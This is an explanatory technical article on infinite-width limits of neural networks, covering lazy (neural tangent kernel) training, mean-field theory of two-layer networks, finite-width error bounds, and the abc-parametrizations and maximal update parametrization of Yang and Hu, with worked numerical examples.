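# Infinite-width limits in which neural networks learn features: mean-field theory and the maximal update parametrization

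## Why the way a network is widened decides whether it learns features

A neural network is a function with very many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the outputs match a set of examples. The weights connect layers of simple units called neurons. The network's width, n, is the number of neurons in a hidden layer (one that lies between input and output). Modern networks have widths in the thousands, and nobody can follow each neuron through training, so theorists study what happens as n grows without bound. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) compares this to the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many particles and then apply to real volumes of gas.

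A neural network has more than one infinite-width limit. Which one it approaches depends on how its builder rescales the output and the learning rate as the network gets wider. In one limit, the network fits its data even though training leaves the hidden layer unchanged, while in others training changes the hidden layer. The two main bodies of work on limits where the hidden layer changes are mean-field theory, which began with networks that have a single hidden layer, and the maximal update parametrization (µP), a set of scaling rules for deeper networks.

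### A two-layer network and its training

The smallest network that shows the effect has one hidden layer. Its input x is a list of numbers, say the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Neuron number i has its own list of incoming weights, wᵢ. It multiplies these with the entries of x and adds up the products to get a number hᵢ, then applies a fixed nonlinear function φ. (A common φ, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero.) The result φ(hᵢ) is the neuron's activation. The output multiplies each activation by an outgoing weight aᵢ, adds up all n products and multiplies the sum by a constant s:

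f(x) = s · (a₁φ(h₁) + a₂φ(h₂) + … + aₙφ(hₙ))

Training starts from random weights and usually proceeds by gradient descent. Each step computes a penalty called the loss, here half the squared difference between the output f(x) and the desired answer y, and shifts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate, η, multiplies that shift. Training is very slow if η is too small, but if η is too large, the output overshoots and the errors grow.

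The constant s matters even though the weights could grow or shrink to compensate for it, because that compensation determines how far each neuron has to move.

### One step with 10,000 neurons

Let n = 10,000, and suppose that the outgoing weights, the hᵢ, the slope of φ, the length of x and the error f(x) − y all have a size of about 1. The loss depends on wᵢ only through neuron i's term in the sum, which is multiplied by s, so one step of gradient descent changes hᵢ by about η·s.

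Multiplying each neuron's shift by s again gives its effect on the output, η·s². The outgoing weight aᵢ appears once in the neuron's shift and again in the shift's effect on the output, so it is squared, and all 10,000 contributions push the output the same way. They add up to η·s²·n. Before training, by contrast, the aᵢ have random signs, so a sum of 10,000 terms of size 1 mostly cancels, leaving about √10,000 = 100.

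| Output factor s | Learning rate η | Output before training | Each neuron moves by | Output moves by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√n = 0.01 | 1 | about 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1/√n = 0.01 | 100 | about 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 1/n = 0.0001 | 1 | about 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 1/n = 0.0001 | 10,000 | about 0.01 | 1 | 1 |

The first and last rows show the two limits. In both, the output moves by about 1, as training requires, but each neuron barely moves with the factor 1/√n, while with 1/n it moves as much as the output does. The second row shows why a higher learning rate doesn't fix the 1/√n network. It makes the neurons move, but it also turns an error of 1 into an error of 100. Training in the third row needs roughly 10,000 times as many steps as in the last row to make the same progress.

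With a million neurons, the first row would be 0.001 and 1, and the last row would still be 1 and 1. The small movements in the first row also do not add up to a large change over a long training run. The output moves by about 1 per step at any width, so the number of steps needed to fit a given dataset does not grow with n, and each neuron's total movement still shrinks to zero as n grows.

This argument counts orders of magnitude for a single step, but more careful derivations give the same result. In *Lecture Notes on Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Networks*, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2023) treat networks of any depth and let the multipliers, initial weights and learning rate each vary as some power of the width, a rule called a parametrization. They require hidden values to start at a size of about 1, and both outputs and hidden values to move at a rate that does not depend on width. The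 output must then carry a factor of 1/√n on top of the usual one. If it is scaled down by less than this, the movement of the hidden layers shrinks to zero as n grows.

### The limit that freezes the hidden layer

A network can learn even if its individual neurons barely change, because its output depends on their sum. Ten thousand shifts of 0.01, all in a helpful direction, are enough to change the output while leaving every activation practically the same. Because the shifts are so small, the network behaves like its linear approximation around the initial weights. In the example, the terms that this approximation drops amount to at most about 0.01, while the output changes by 1.

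For a linear model, a training step on one input x′ changes the output at another input x in proportion to a fixed number, which measures the similarity of the two inputs as computed from the untrained network. A function that assigns such similarities is called a kernel, and this one is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Training then reduces to kernel regression, an older statistical method that predicts the answer for a new input from the answers for similar ones, which is why this limit is called the kernel limit. At infinite width, the kernel does not depend on which random weights the network started from.

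*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) calls this behaviour lazy training and shows that it is caused by the scale of the output, not by width itself. Almost any model whose output starts near zero will train lazily if that output is multiplied by a large enough constant, because tiny changes in the weights then change the output as much as training requires. For two-layer networks, the paper proves that training becomes lazy whenever n·s grows without bound, as it does with s = 1/√n. With s = 1/n, the product stays at 1. In this critical case the output is an average over neurons, and the mean-field limit describes the network with an equation for the distribution of neurons instead of a list of individual ones.

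The contrast also shows up in a network of quite modest size. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment by Chizat and colleagues in which a network of 200 neurons learns to imitate a "teacher" network of three neurons, on inputs with two coordinates. They set the output factor to α/n. With α = 0.1 the neurons' weights grew and gathered around the teacher's three directions. With α = 30 they hardly moved, although the loss still fell. (At this width, a factor of 1/√n corresponds to an α of about 14.)

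Networks whose neurons move during training do not always predict better. In *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020) varied the output factor over eleven orders of magnitude on several image datasets. Fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives input from the whole layer below, generally did better when lazy. Convolutional networks, which scan an image with small shared filters, made fewer errors on CIFAR-10 photographs when their hidden layers changed.

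Some researchers object to the word "frozen". St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, point out that each neuron's change vanishes but the combined change of the layer does not, and they conclude that the division into lazy and feature-learning networks may be too simple. They are right about the combined change. If 10,000 neurons each change by 0.01, the vector of changes has length 1, and this length is the same at any width. But the vector of hidden values has length 100, so the layer has changed by one per cent, and the percentage is smaller in a wider network. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, uses this relative measure, by which the kernel limit does freeze the hidden layer.

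### Bayesian learning as a stand-in for training

Many results about these limits analyse Bayesian learning instead of gradient descent. Bayesian learning is an idealization that is often easier to solve because it describes only the end of training. It starts from a prior distribution over weights, typically the one used to initialize the network, and gives more probability to weights that fit the data better. The resulting distribution, called the posterior, stands in for the trained network. Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, use the fact that gradient descent with weight decay (a steady pull of all weights towards zero) and added random noise eventually samples from such a posterior, provided the learning rate is small. For ordinary training, the match is an assumption. Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field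 Bayesian Neural Networks*, explicitly do not claim that arbitrary training algorithms find the posterior.

The output factor matters here for much the same reason as before. Suppose a network with n = 10,000 neurons must output 1 to fit the data. With s = 1/√n = 0.01, the terms in the sum must add up to 100, an average of 0.01 each, which is common in random networks. With s = 1/n = 0.0001, the average term must be 1. Random networks almost never reach that average, and the few that do have a visibly different population of neurons. So at infinite width, fitting the data leaves the Bayesian network's population of neurons unchanged under 1/√n but changes it under 1/n. Under 1/n, the prior probability of a good fit falls exponentially with width, and Vaintrob and Hänni use the rate of this fall as their measure of a task's difficulty. *Beyond NNGP* (2026) likewise uses large deviations, the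 mathematics of rare events, to describe feature learning in wide Bayesian networks.

### Two meanings of "feature"

In the weak sense, a feature is whatever a hidden layer computes from the input, and "feature learning" means only that training changes the hidden activations by an amount that does not vanish as the network gets wider. Simon and colleagues call this the minimum that everyone agrees on, and any stronger definition is disputed.

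In the strong sense, a feature is a particular property of the input that a network has learned to represent and use. This is the usual meaning in interpretability research, which studies the insides of trained networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) gives curves, the Golden Gate Bridge and positive sentiment as examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) requires that some structure in the activations both predict the presence of a concept and matter causally for it. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) notes that most definitions in interpretability lack mathematical precision, while the theorists' definition, which refers to changes in the kernel, is precise but hard to interpret.

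The calculation with 10,000 neurons concerns features only in the weak sense. It used the length of x and the size of the error, but not what the photograph showed or whether its label was correct, so random labels would have given the same table.

Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, once with the true labels and once with shuffled labels, which leave nothing general to learn. The distance the kernel moved during training did not distinguish the two cases. In fully connected networks on an artificial task, this distance rose only for true labels once there were about 3,000 examples, but rescaling the output removed the difference while test error stayed about the same. These results show that usefulness cannot be inferred from movement alone, so a proof that features change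 during training does not establish what they change into. The experiments are small, though, and do not show that movement and usefulness are unrelated in a large language model.

### What might the limits tell us?

Researchers disagree about whether the infinite-width limits in which features change during training can also be used to identify which features, in the strong sense, a large trained network learns. They have given at least three answers.

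The most ambitious claim is that the limit describes real networks, including the features they learn. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2024), in *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks*, report that when they widened image and language networks under µP, the loss curves, the outputs on single test examples and the internal representations all began to coincide at widths used in practice. If this holds generally, solving the limit would in principle also reveal the features. Simon and colleagues call the underlying conjecture the Discretization Hypothesis and list it as an open problem. It states that a finite network approximates an infinite one as a computer's grid approximates a continuous equation.

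A more modest answer is that the limits fix the size of the updates and little else. Karkada derives the whole range from the kernel limit to µP by counting powers of the width, and finds only one free choice, which is how much the hidden layers move. He adds that the derivation controls only the size of the representations and their updates, and that their quality is not yet understood. A commenter on the forum post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* describes µP more bluntly as just solving for the values that keep activations at a stable size. On this view, µP may be excellent engineering, but the features come from the data and the course of training, which the scaling argument does not cover.

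Some researchers think that feature learning depends on effects that the infinite-width limit leaves out. In the two-layer model of Göring, Nam and colleagues, which uses the 1/√n factor, the neurons don't change at infinite width. At finite width, once there is enough data, the network abruptly aligns with its target as a few neurons specialize and most stay near where they began. If real networks learn features this way, taking the width n to infinity removes the process that produces them. However, the infinite network in that comparison is the kernel one, so the result is more direct evidence against the kernel limit than against the mean-field limit.

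## The case that learned features are a distribution of neurons

The claim that a limit contains a network's features is easiest to assess for networks with one hidden layer, because their mathematics is simplest. Four research groups independently worked out the mean-field limit of such networks in 2018. In their theory, the output depends only on the distribution of the neurons, just as the pressure of a gas depends only on the distribution of its molecules. On this view, the shape of the neurons' distribution is what the network has learned.

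### From a list of neurons to a distribution

The derivation starts from the two-layer network with output factor 1/n. Let θ stand for everything that belongs to one neuron, which is its incoming weights w and its outgoing weight a, and let g(x; θ) = a·φ(w·x) be its contribution. The output is then an average:

f(x) = (1/n) · (g(x; θ₁) + g(x; θ₂) + … + g(x; θₙ))

An average does not depend on the order of its terms. It depends only on what fraction of the neurons has which weights, and a distribution ρ over the possible values of θ records exactly that:

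f(x; ρ) = ∫ g(x; θ) ρ(dθ)

The integral is the average of g over neurons drawn from ρ. For a network of 10,000 neurons, ρ consists of 10,000 points, each with probability 1/10,000. In the infinite-width limit, ρ can be a smooth density.

The loss depends on ρ alone too. Multiplying out ½(f(x) − y)² gives three terms: ½y², −y·f(x) and ½f(x)². Averaging them over the data (written E) and inserting the formula for f gives

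L(ρ) = ½E[y²] + ∫ V(θ) ρ(dθ) + ½ ∫∫ U(θ, θ′) ρ(dθ) ρ(dθ′)

V(θ) = −E[y · g(x; θ)]

U(θ, θ′) = E[g(x; θ) · g(x; θ′)]

The term V is low when a neuron's output tends to agree with the right answer, which lowers the loss. The term U is high for a pair of neurons that produce the same output on the same inputs, so duplicate neurons raise the loss. *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, 2018) uses this form of the loss, apart from the factor ½.

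### Each neuron descends a surface that all of them shape

Gradient descent moves each θᵢ in the direction that lowers L fastest. Neuron i has a share of only 1/n in ρ, so the slope of L with respect to θᵢ is 1/n times the slope of

Ψ(θ; ρ) = V(θ) + ∫ U(θ, θ′) ρ(dθ′)

(The factor ½ disappears because neuron i occurs in each of its pairs twice, once in either position.) A learning rate proportional to n cancels the 1/n, which is why the last row of the earlier table had a learning rate of 10,000. If the steps are small, training becomes a continuous motion:

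dθᵢ/dt = −∇Ψ(θᵢ; ρ)

Each neuron slides downhill on the surface Ψ, and the surface is the same for all of them. Inserting the definitions of V and U shows what it consists of:

Ψ(θ; ρ) = E[(f(x; ρ) − y) · g(x; θ)]

This is the network's current error multiplied by what a neuron with weights θ would output, averaged over the data. Where f is too low, a neuron lowers this quantity by raising its output. The other neurons affect it only through f. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) explains that physicists use the term *mean-field* when particles interact only through a field to which each contributes about equally, and that in a two-layer network this field is the function f.

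Since all neurons obey the same rule, following them is the same as following ρ:

∂ρ/∂t = ∇ · (ρ ∇Ψ(θ; ρ))

Equations of this kind also describe fluids, and here the density at a point changes only as neurons move to or from neighbouring points. The width n no longer appears, so networks with ten thousand and with a million neurons are two samples of the same solution. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2018), in *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks*, prove this as a law of large numbers. As the network and the number of training steps grow together, the network's actual distribution of neurons converges to the solution of such an equation.

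Mathematicians call the motion a Wasserstein gradient flow. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions measures how far the neurons of one must move to turn it into the other. The flow lowers the loss as steeply as possible with respect to this distance.

### Convex in the distribution but not in the weights

A function is convex if its value halfway between any two points is never higher than the average of its values at those points. Such a function has no valley above its lowest level where descent could get stuck.

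The loss of a neural network is not a convex function of its weights. Suppose the input is a single number x, the target is |x|, and the network averages two ReLU neurons whose outgoing weights stay at 1. Incoming weights of 2 and −2 fit the target perfectly, because one neuron outputs 2x when x is positive, the other outputs 2|x| when x is negative, and their average is |x|. Swapping the two weights gives an equally good fit. Halfway between these two solutions, both weights are 0 and the network outputs 0 for every x, so the loss is positive there, although it is zero at both solutions.

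The two solutions are the same distribution, with half of the neurons at 2 and half at −2. Mixing any two distributions half and half gives a network with half of its neurons from each, whereas averaging the weights creates neurons that neither network had. The mixed network's output is the average of the two outputs. The squared error of an average is never larger than the average of the squared errors, so L is convex in ρ.

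Mei and colleagues warn that convexity does not guarantee success, because gradient descent can only move neurons along continuous paths. Mixing in a better distribution would require some neurons to jump to different weights. Suppose the target is |x|, x is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and all neurons start with positive weights. Every neuron then outputs zero at x = −1. Training brings the average weight to 1, which fits x = 1, and then stops with the output at x = −1 still wrong. In this state, Ψ is zero for every positive weight and slopes downwards for negative ones, so gradient descent moves none of the neurons.

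Training stops whenever the gradient of Ψ is zero at every neuron's position. The loss is at its global minimum only if every neuron is also at a global minimum of Ψ. The main theorems of the field give conditions under which training does not stop before the loss reaches its global minimum.

### Two ways to guarantee the best distribution

One way is to spread the neurons out at the start. If one per cent of the neurons in the example have negative weights, they are on the slope and move until the output at −1 is right, when their weights average −100. Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, turn this into a theorem with two main conditions. The initial distribution must cover every direction that the weights can point in. The neurons must also be homogeneous, meaning that multiplying their weights (or at least the outgoing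 ones) by a positive factor multiplies their contribution by a fixed power of that factor. If training then converges to a distribution, that distribution has the lowest possible loss.

The proof works much as in the example. Suppose training settled on a distribution that is not optimal. Then there is a direction in which adding neurons would improve the objective, as measured by Ψ. Some neurons already point in that direction, because a continuous flow that starts with every direction covered keeps them all covered. These neurons would grow as long as this improved the objective, so training could not have settled. *A Rigorous Framework for the Mean Field Limit of Multilayer Neural Networks* (2020) uses this mechanism to extend the two-layer result to non-convex losses.

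*Statistical optimal transport* (2024) argues that ρ does more than rename the weights. A distribution can start with neurons in every direction, which no finite network can do, and the theorem requires such a starting point.

The other way is to add noise. Mei and colleagues analyse training with weight decay and a small random change to each weight at every step. In the example, these changes would move some of the positive neurons across to the negative side. The limit of this noisy training minimizes the loss plus a penalty on large weights and a penalty on very uneven distributions. That sum has exactly one minimum, and they prove that training converges to it from almost any smooth starting distribution. The final loss is somewhat higher, by an amount that grows with the noise and with the number of weights per neuron, D.

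Neither theorem states how long convergence takes. *Analysis of a Two-Layer Neural Network via Displacement Convexity* (2019) points this out and predicts that useful rates will require special assumptions about the data and the activation function. For noisy training, *Mean-Field Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) shows that the distance to the minimum shrinks by a constant factor per unit of time, but that factor can be very close to one. Based on their proof, Mei and colleagues expect convergence time to grow exponentially with D in general, although they say one can construct examples in which it does not grow with D.

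*Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) notes that, for training without noise, the theorem holds only for infinitely many neurons in a single hidden layer, and that nobody has proved the flow always converges. Chizat and Bach think a flow that never settles is unlikely in practice but could not rule it out. Little had changed by the end of 2025, when *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning* described global convergence as out of reach for general flows of this type. It gives the two-layer ReLU network as a case where the theorem holds, provided the initial distribution is a smooth density.

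Training seems to need far fewer neurons than the infinitely many the theorems assume, at least on easy problems like those in Chizat and Bach's small experiments. They trained ReLU networks to imitate a network of four neurons, and training failed with 5 neurons but succeeded with 10 and with 100. On several artificial problems, training needed only slightly more neurons than the simplest solution contains. If the neurons are instead placed on a fixed grid and only their outgoing weights are trained, the number needed grows exponentially with the dimension.

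### How far a real network strays from the limit

The neurons of a real network are a random sample from ρ. At the start of training, an average over n of them is off by about 1/√n, or one per cent for 10,000 neurons. Training can amplify this error, because a small error in f causes an error in Ψ, which slightly alters the path of every neuron and increases the error in f.

Mei and colleagues prove that the difference in loss between the network and its limit, up to training time T, is at most of the order of e^(CT)·√(D/n) for some constant C, plus a similar term for the learning rate. (One unit of time is the number of steps in which a neuron typically moves by about 1.) By this bound a network needs many more neurons than each neuron has weights. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2019), in *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks*, removed the dependence on D. If the outgoing weights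 stay fixed, the difference due to finite width is at most about

K · e^(KT) · √(log n) / √n

where K depends on how regular the data and the activation function are. If the outgoing weights are trained as well, e^(KT) becomes e^(KT³).

The exponential is a severe restriction. If K = 1 and we ignore the logarithm, guaranteeing a difference below 0.1 requires about 5,500 neurons for T = 2, 300,000 for T = 4 and 890 million for T = 8. Each extra unit of time multiplies the required width by 7.4. With trained outgoing weights, going from T = 2 to T = 3 multiplies it by about 3 × 10¹⁶. If T is exponential in D, as it may be for noisy training, the required width is the exponential of an exponential. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen do not expect a better bound in general, because their assumptions also admit unstable systems, in which small differences do grow exponentially. They conclude that the bound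 is useful when training converges quickly.

The actual difference may be far smaller when training is well behaved. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, calculate that it stays of order 1/√n at any finite time and, under certain conditions, shrinks to order 1/n if training continues long enough. They call this healing, and it can happen in the network that learns |x|. With 10,000 neurons, the share that starts with negative weights might be 49.5 per cent instead of 50. The output on negative inputs is then slightly too low, so Ψ slopes more steeply on that side, and the negative neurons grow until the shortfall is gone.

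They acknowledge that their argument is a physicist's calculation, not a complete proof. They checked it by training networks to reproduce the energy function of a physical model of interacting spins in up to 25 dimensions, and the error fell with width as predicted. So the proven bounds are too weak to justify using the limit for long training runs, but that doesn't show that real networks deviate from the limit as much as the bounds allow.

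### A problem in which one number describes a neuron

The equation for ρ is hard to solve in general, so Mei and colleagues chose a highly symmetric classification problem. Each input has d coordinates drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. The standard deviation is 1 + Δ for the class labelled +1 and 1 − Δ for the class labelled −1. Because both classes have the same centre, no flat boundary separates them, and the network has to learn to classify inputs by their distance from the centre. Its outgoing weights are fixed at 1. The activation function φ equals −2.5 for inputs below 0.5 and 7.5 for inputs above 1.5, and increases linearly in between.

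A neuron computes w·x. Because the clouds look the same from every direction, the distribution of w·x depends only on r, the length of w. For each class, w·x follows a bell curve, with standard deviation (1 + Δ)r for one class and (1 − Δ)r for the other. If the initial distribution of weights is the same in every direction, the symmetry of the problem keeps it that way during training. A distribution over d-dimensional vectors then reduces to a distribution over one number, r. This reduction works only in the infinite-width limit, because no finite set of vectors stays the same under every rotation, as a smooth distribution can.

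If d is very large, the field also becomes simple. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, and as a result the network gives practically the same output to all members of a class. Call these outputs m₊ and m₋. Training should bring them to +1 and −1. The surface on which the neurons move is then

Ψ(r) = ½(m₊ − 1) · q((1 + Δ)r) + ½(m₋ + 1) · q((1 − Δ)r)

where q(t) is the average of φ over a bell curve with standard deviation t. All that a neuron responds to is a pair of numbers, the errors on the two classes.

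The solution can be worked out by hand. The function q rises from −2.5 at t = 0 towards 2.5, passing −1 at about t = 0.92 and +1 at about t = 2.58. For Δ = 0.47, a neuron of length r = 1.75 has (1 + Δ)r = 2.57 and (1 − Δ)r = 0.93, so its average outputs are very close to +1 and −1. A population in which every neuron has this length therefore solves the problem. Mei and colleagues prove that below this value of Δ, where the clouds are more alike, the best population still has a single length but leaves some error. Above it, zero error is possible, for example with neurons of two different lengths.

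In real training with 40 input coordinates, 800 neurons and Δ = 0.8, the histogram of lengths also followed the equation's solution throughout. Mei and colleagues prove that, for large d, ordinary gradient descent comes close to the lowest possible loss after a number of examples proportional to d and independent of the width.

In a harder version of the problem, the two clouds differ only within a subspace that is not specified in advance, so the network has to learn which inputs to use. Two numbers describe each neuron, the length r₁ of its weights inside that subspace and the length r₂ outside it. Mei and colleagues also ran this version with ReLU neurons that had trainable outgoing weights and offsets, which makes four numbers per neuron. Their network had 800 neurons and 320 input dimensions, 60 of them relevant. The loss stayed level for long stretches between drops, and the equation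 reproduced both this curve and the average of r₁.

The theory can also predict when training fails. With an activation function that dips and then rises, training on the original problem ended at a low loss from one scale of initial weights and at a high loss from another. The equation predicted both outcomes. Mei and colleagues stress that none of these examples is realistic, since they picked the data to make the calculation possible.

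### What the shape of ρ offers

Supporters of the mean-field view can cite the harder version as a case where the limit describes features in the strong sense. The relevant subspace is a specific property of the input, and the distribution of r₁ and r₂ describes how strongly the neurons respond to it. More generally, such features are where ρ ends up, such as a cluster of neurons in one direction or a spread of neurons within one subspace.

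The distribution also determines which inputs the network treats as similar. Mei and colleagues (2019) show that a mean-field network behaves at each moment like a kernel method whose kernel is computed from the current ρ, so the kernel changes as ρ does. The large output factor behind lazy training slows this change to a halt, which makes the kernel limit a special case of mean-field theory. With suitably scaled initial weights, the kernel limit also describes early training, before the neurons have moved far.

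The distribution ρ is a complete description, since two networks with the same ρ compute the same function, but it can still be hard to interpret. A neuron that takes a small photograph as input has thousands of incoming weights, so ρ is a distribution in thousands of dimensions, and the equation does not label the structures that form there. In the Gaussian problem, the researchers knew which one or two numbers to look at because they knew the symmetry of the data. Nobody knows which numbers to look at for natural images or text. The strongest claim that a solved limit yields recognizable features without this knowledge comes from other tasks, such as modular addition.

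### Neurons trained alone against a fixed background

When training has come to rest, ρ and Ψ must fit each other, because Ψ determines where neurons settle and the settled neurons determine Ψ. Physicists call this self-consistency. For noisy training, Mei and colleagues write it as an equation for the final distribution:

ρ(θ) ∝ exp(−β · [Ψ(θ; ρ) + ½λ‖θ‖²])

Here β is large when the noise is small, and λ is the strength of the pull towards zero. Neurons are most common where the expression in brackets is lowest. The distribution appears on both sides of the equation, so inserting it on the right must give the same distribution on the left. Mei and colleagues prove that at most one distribution satisfies this condition and gives the minimized quantity a finite value.

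If a neuron responds only to the background f, as the equation implies, then neurons trained one at a time against the finished background should end up distributed like those trained together. Vaintrob and Greenspan (2026) tested this in *Mean field sequence* with a wide two-layer network that had learned a function of two input coordinates from unlimited data. Each neuron has two incoming weights, so it can be plotted as a point in a plane, and the trained network's points formed a cloverleaf.

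They then froze this network as the background and took 2,048 new neurons with random initial weights. Each new neuron learned the task in combination with the background, without interacting with the other new neurons. The 2,048 dots formed the same cloverleaf, and a network assembled from these neurons had a very similar loss. When the researchers used a wrong background, a network closer to the kernel limit, the new neurons did not line up with it.

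The background already performed the task, but it must have left a small error for the new neurons to learn from. If the error were exactly zero, Ψ would be flat, and the equation above would give a round cloud instead of a cloverleaf. A large β amplifies the small error enough for a cloverleaf to satisfy the equation. The pull towards zero ensures that some error remains, because without an error nothing would stop the weights from shrinking.

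The wrong background is an important control because it shows that an arbitrary set of neurons does not reproduce itself. The experiment supports the claim that the trained distribution is self-consistent, but it covered only one toy problem, and Vaintrob and Greenspan present the match mainly as pictures. They did not test whether training finds that distribution from other starting points.

### Are the neurons independent?

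Sirignano and Spiliopoulos show that the trained neurons of a two-layer network become statistically independent as the width grows. A critic could take this as proof that the theory leaves out what is essential to a network, the division of the computation among its neurons.

The network that learns |x| shows how both can be true. Suppose it has ten neurons, four of which start with negative weights. To fit the target, those four must reach an average of −2.5 and the other six an average of about 1.67. If a fifth neuron had started on the negative side, the averages would be −2 and 2. Each neuron's final weights therefore depend on the other neurons, but only through their combined output. Given that output, knowing the weights of neuron 3 would not help us predict those of neuron 7. In a network of 10,000 neurons, the negative share is always close to one half, so the shared output hardly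 varies from run to run and the dependence fades. The division of labour between negative and positive neurons remains, and appears as the two halves of ρ.

Vaintrob and Greenspan compare this to a bakery in a large economy. Prices affect the bakery, and all bakeries together affect prices, but no single bakery does. They state the exact condition as conditional independence, which means that the small parts must be at least approximately independent of each other given the background. The condition fails in physical systems where each particle interacts mainly with a few neighbours. It is plausible for a wide two-layer network, in which every neuron acts on every other through their shared output.

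The objection still partly applies to features that depend on a few particular neurons. If two neurons out of 10,000 together process a rare kind of input, they make up 0.02 per cent of the distribution ρ, and their share goes to zero as the width grows. They also have almost no effect on the output unless their weights grow to compensate. Mean-field theory describes computation spread over a fixed fraction of the neurons, so its account of features depends on the assumption that networks compute them this way.

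## The case that deep networks too have a feature-learning limit

Mean-field theory describes each neuron by its own weights. In a network with one hidden layer, the number of these weights does not depend on the network's width. But each neuron in a second hidden layer has n incoming weights, one from every neuron in the first, so the number of weights per neuron grows with the width and there is no fixed space on which to define the distribution ρ.

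Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, avoided the problem by tracking the distribution of activations instead of weights. They showed that deep networks have limits in which the hidden layers change, and worked out which scalings lead to them.

### Random sums and aligned sums

Let W be the matrix of weights between two hidden layers of n = 10,000 neurons. Its entries start out random, with a size of about 1/√n = 0.01. If the activations of the first layer have a size of about 1, each neuron in the second layer adds up 10,000 products of size about 0.01 with random signs. Most of these products cancel, which leaves a sum of about √10,000 × 0.01 = 1.

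The changes that training makes to W add up differently. A gradient step changes each weight in proportion to the activation of its input neuron. When a similar input passes through the network again, these changes are multiplied by similar activations, so the products mostly share a sign and few of them cancel. To move a second-layer neuron by 1, each of its 10,000 weights needs to change by only 0.0001, which is one per cent of its initial size. Microsoft Research's *On infinitely wide neural networks that exhibit feature learning*, a plain-language account of the work, gives the difference between the two kinds of sum as a factor of √n.

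So a deep network can transform its hidden layers while each weight between them barely changes. Some earlier extensions of mean-field theory avoided random sums by starting these weights at a size of 1/n. *A Rigorous Framework for the Mean Field Limit of Multilayer Neural Networks* covers this case. But Yang and Hu point out that random sums then shrink towards zero, and the network stays at its initial function.

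### Every scaling as a set of exponents

Yang and Hu describe a parametrization by three kinds of exponent:

- **a** sets a multiplier. The network computes with W = n^(−a) · w, where w holds the numbers that training adjusts.
- **b** sets the initial size. Each entry of w starts as a random number of size n^(−b).
- **c** sets the learning rate, which is η · n^(−c) for some η that does not depend on the width.

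Each layer has its own a and b, but the whole network shares a single c. (Here a no longer stands for an outgoing weight.) Layers can still learn at different speeds because each layer's multiplier acts twice. It scales the gradient with respect to w, and then scales the effect on W of the resulting change in w. One step therefore changes W in proportion to n^(−c−2a).

This also means that different exponents can describe the same training run. If we add ½ to every a, subtract ½ from every b and subtract 1 from c, the network computes the same function at every step.

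A parametrization is stable if the hidden values start at a size of about 1 and neither they nor the output grows without bound as the network gets wider. A parametrization is trivial if training leaves the output unchanged in the infinite-width limit. To tell which parametrizations are stable, we need to know how much training changes the hidden values.

Write A and B for the exponents of the output layer. Its weights start at a size of n^(−A−B), and training adds changes of size n^(−2A−c). Let q be the smaller of A + B and 2A + c, so that n^(−q) is the larger of these two sizes. The gradient that reaches a hidden layer also has size n^(−q). One step therefore changes each weight in a middle layer by about n^(−q−c−2a), and adding up n aligned products multiplies this by n. In the first hidden layer, the sum runs over the coordinates of the input, whose number is fixed, so there is no factor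 of n. The last hidden layer changes by about n^(−r), where the largest contribution determines r:

r = q + c − 1 + m

Here m is the smallest of 2a + 1 for the first layer and 2a for each middle layer. Yang and Hu prove that a parametrization is stable exactly when it meets three conditions:

1. At the start, a + b is 0 in the first layer and ½ in every middle layer, and A + B is at least ½.
2. The hidden layers do not blow up, which requires r ≥ 0.
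3. The output does not blow up, which requires 2A + c ≥ 1 and A + B + r ≥ 1.

The two inequalities in the last condition limit how much the output can change through new output weights and through new activations. If equality holds in at least one, the output changes by a non-vanishing amount and the parametrization is non-trivial.

| Parametrization | a (first, middle, output) | b (first, middle, output) | c | r | Hidden layers in the limit |
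|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with learning rate 1/n | 0, 0, 0 | 0, ½, ½ | 1 | ½ | unchanged |
| Kernel scaling | 0, ½, ½ | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | ½ | unchanged |
| Mean-field, one hidden layer | 0, none, 1 | 0, none, 0 | −1 | 0 | change |
| µP | −½, 0, ½ | ½, ½, ½ | 0 | 0 | change |

With one hidden layer, µP and the mean-field scaling are the same. Adding ½ to each a in the µP row, subtracting ½ from each b and subtracting 1 from c gives the mean-field row.

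### Why the usual scaling ends in the kernel limit

The standard parametrization (SP) is the default in common software such as PyTorch. It has no multipliers and uses one learning rate for all layers. Yang and Hu illustrate the problem with SP by training only the middle matrix W of a linear network with two hidden layers.

Let n = 10,000 again. The output weights have size 0.01 and the first-layer values have size 1. With learning rate η, one step moves each second-layer neuron by about η × 0.01 × 10,000 = 100η. The step therefore changes the output by the sum of 10,000 aligned terms of size 0.01 × 100η, which is 10,000η. To keep the output's movement at 1, η must be 0.0001, so each neuron moves by only 0.01, as in the two-layer network with the factor 1/√n.

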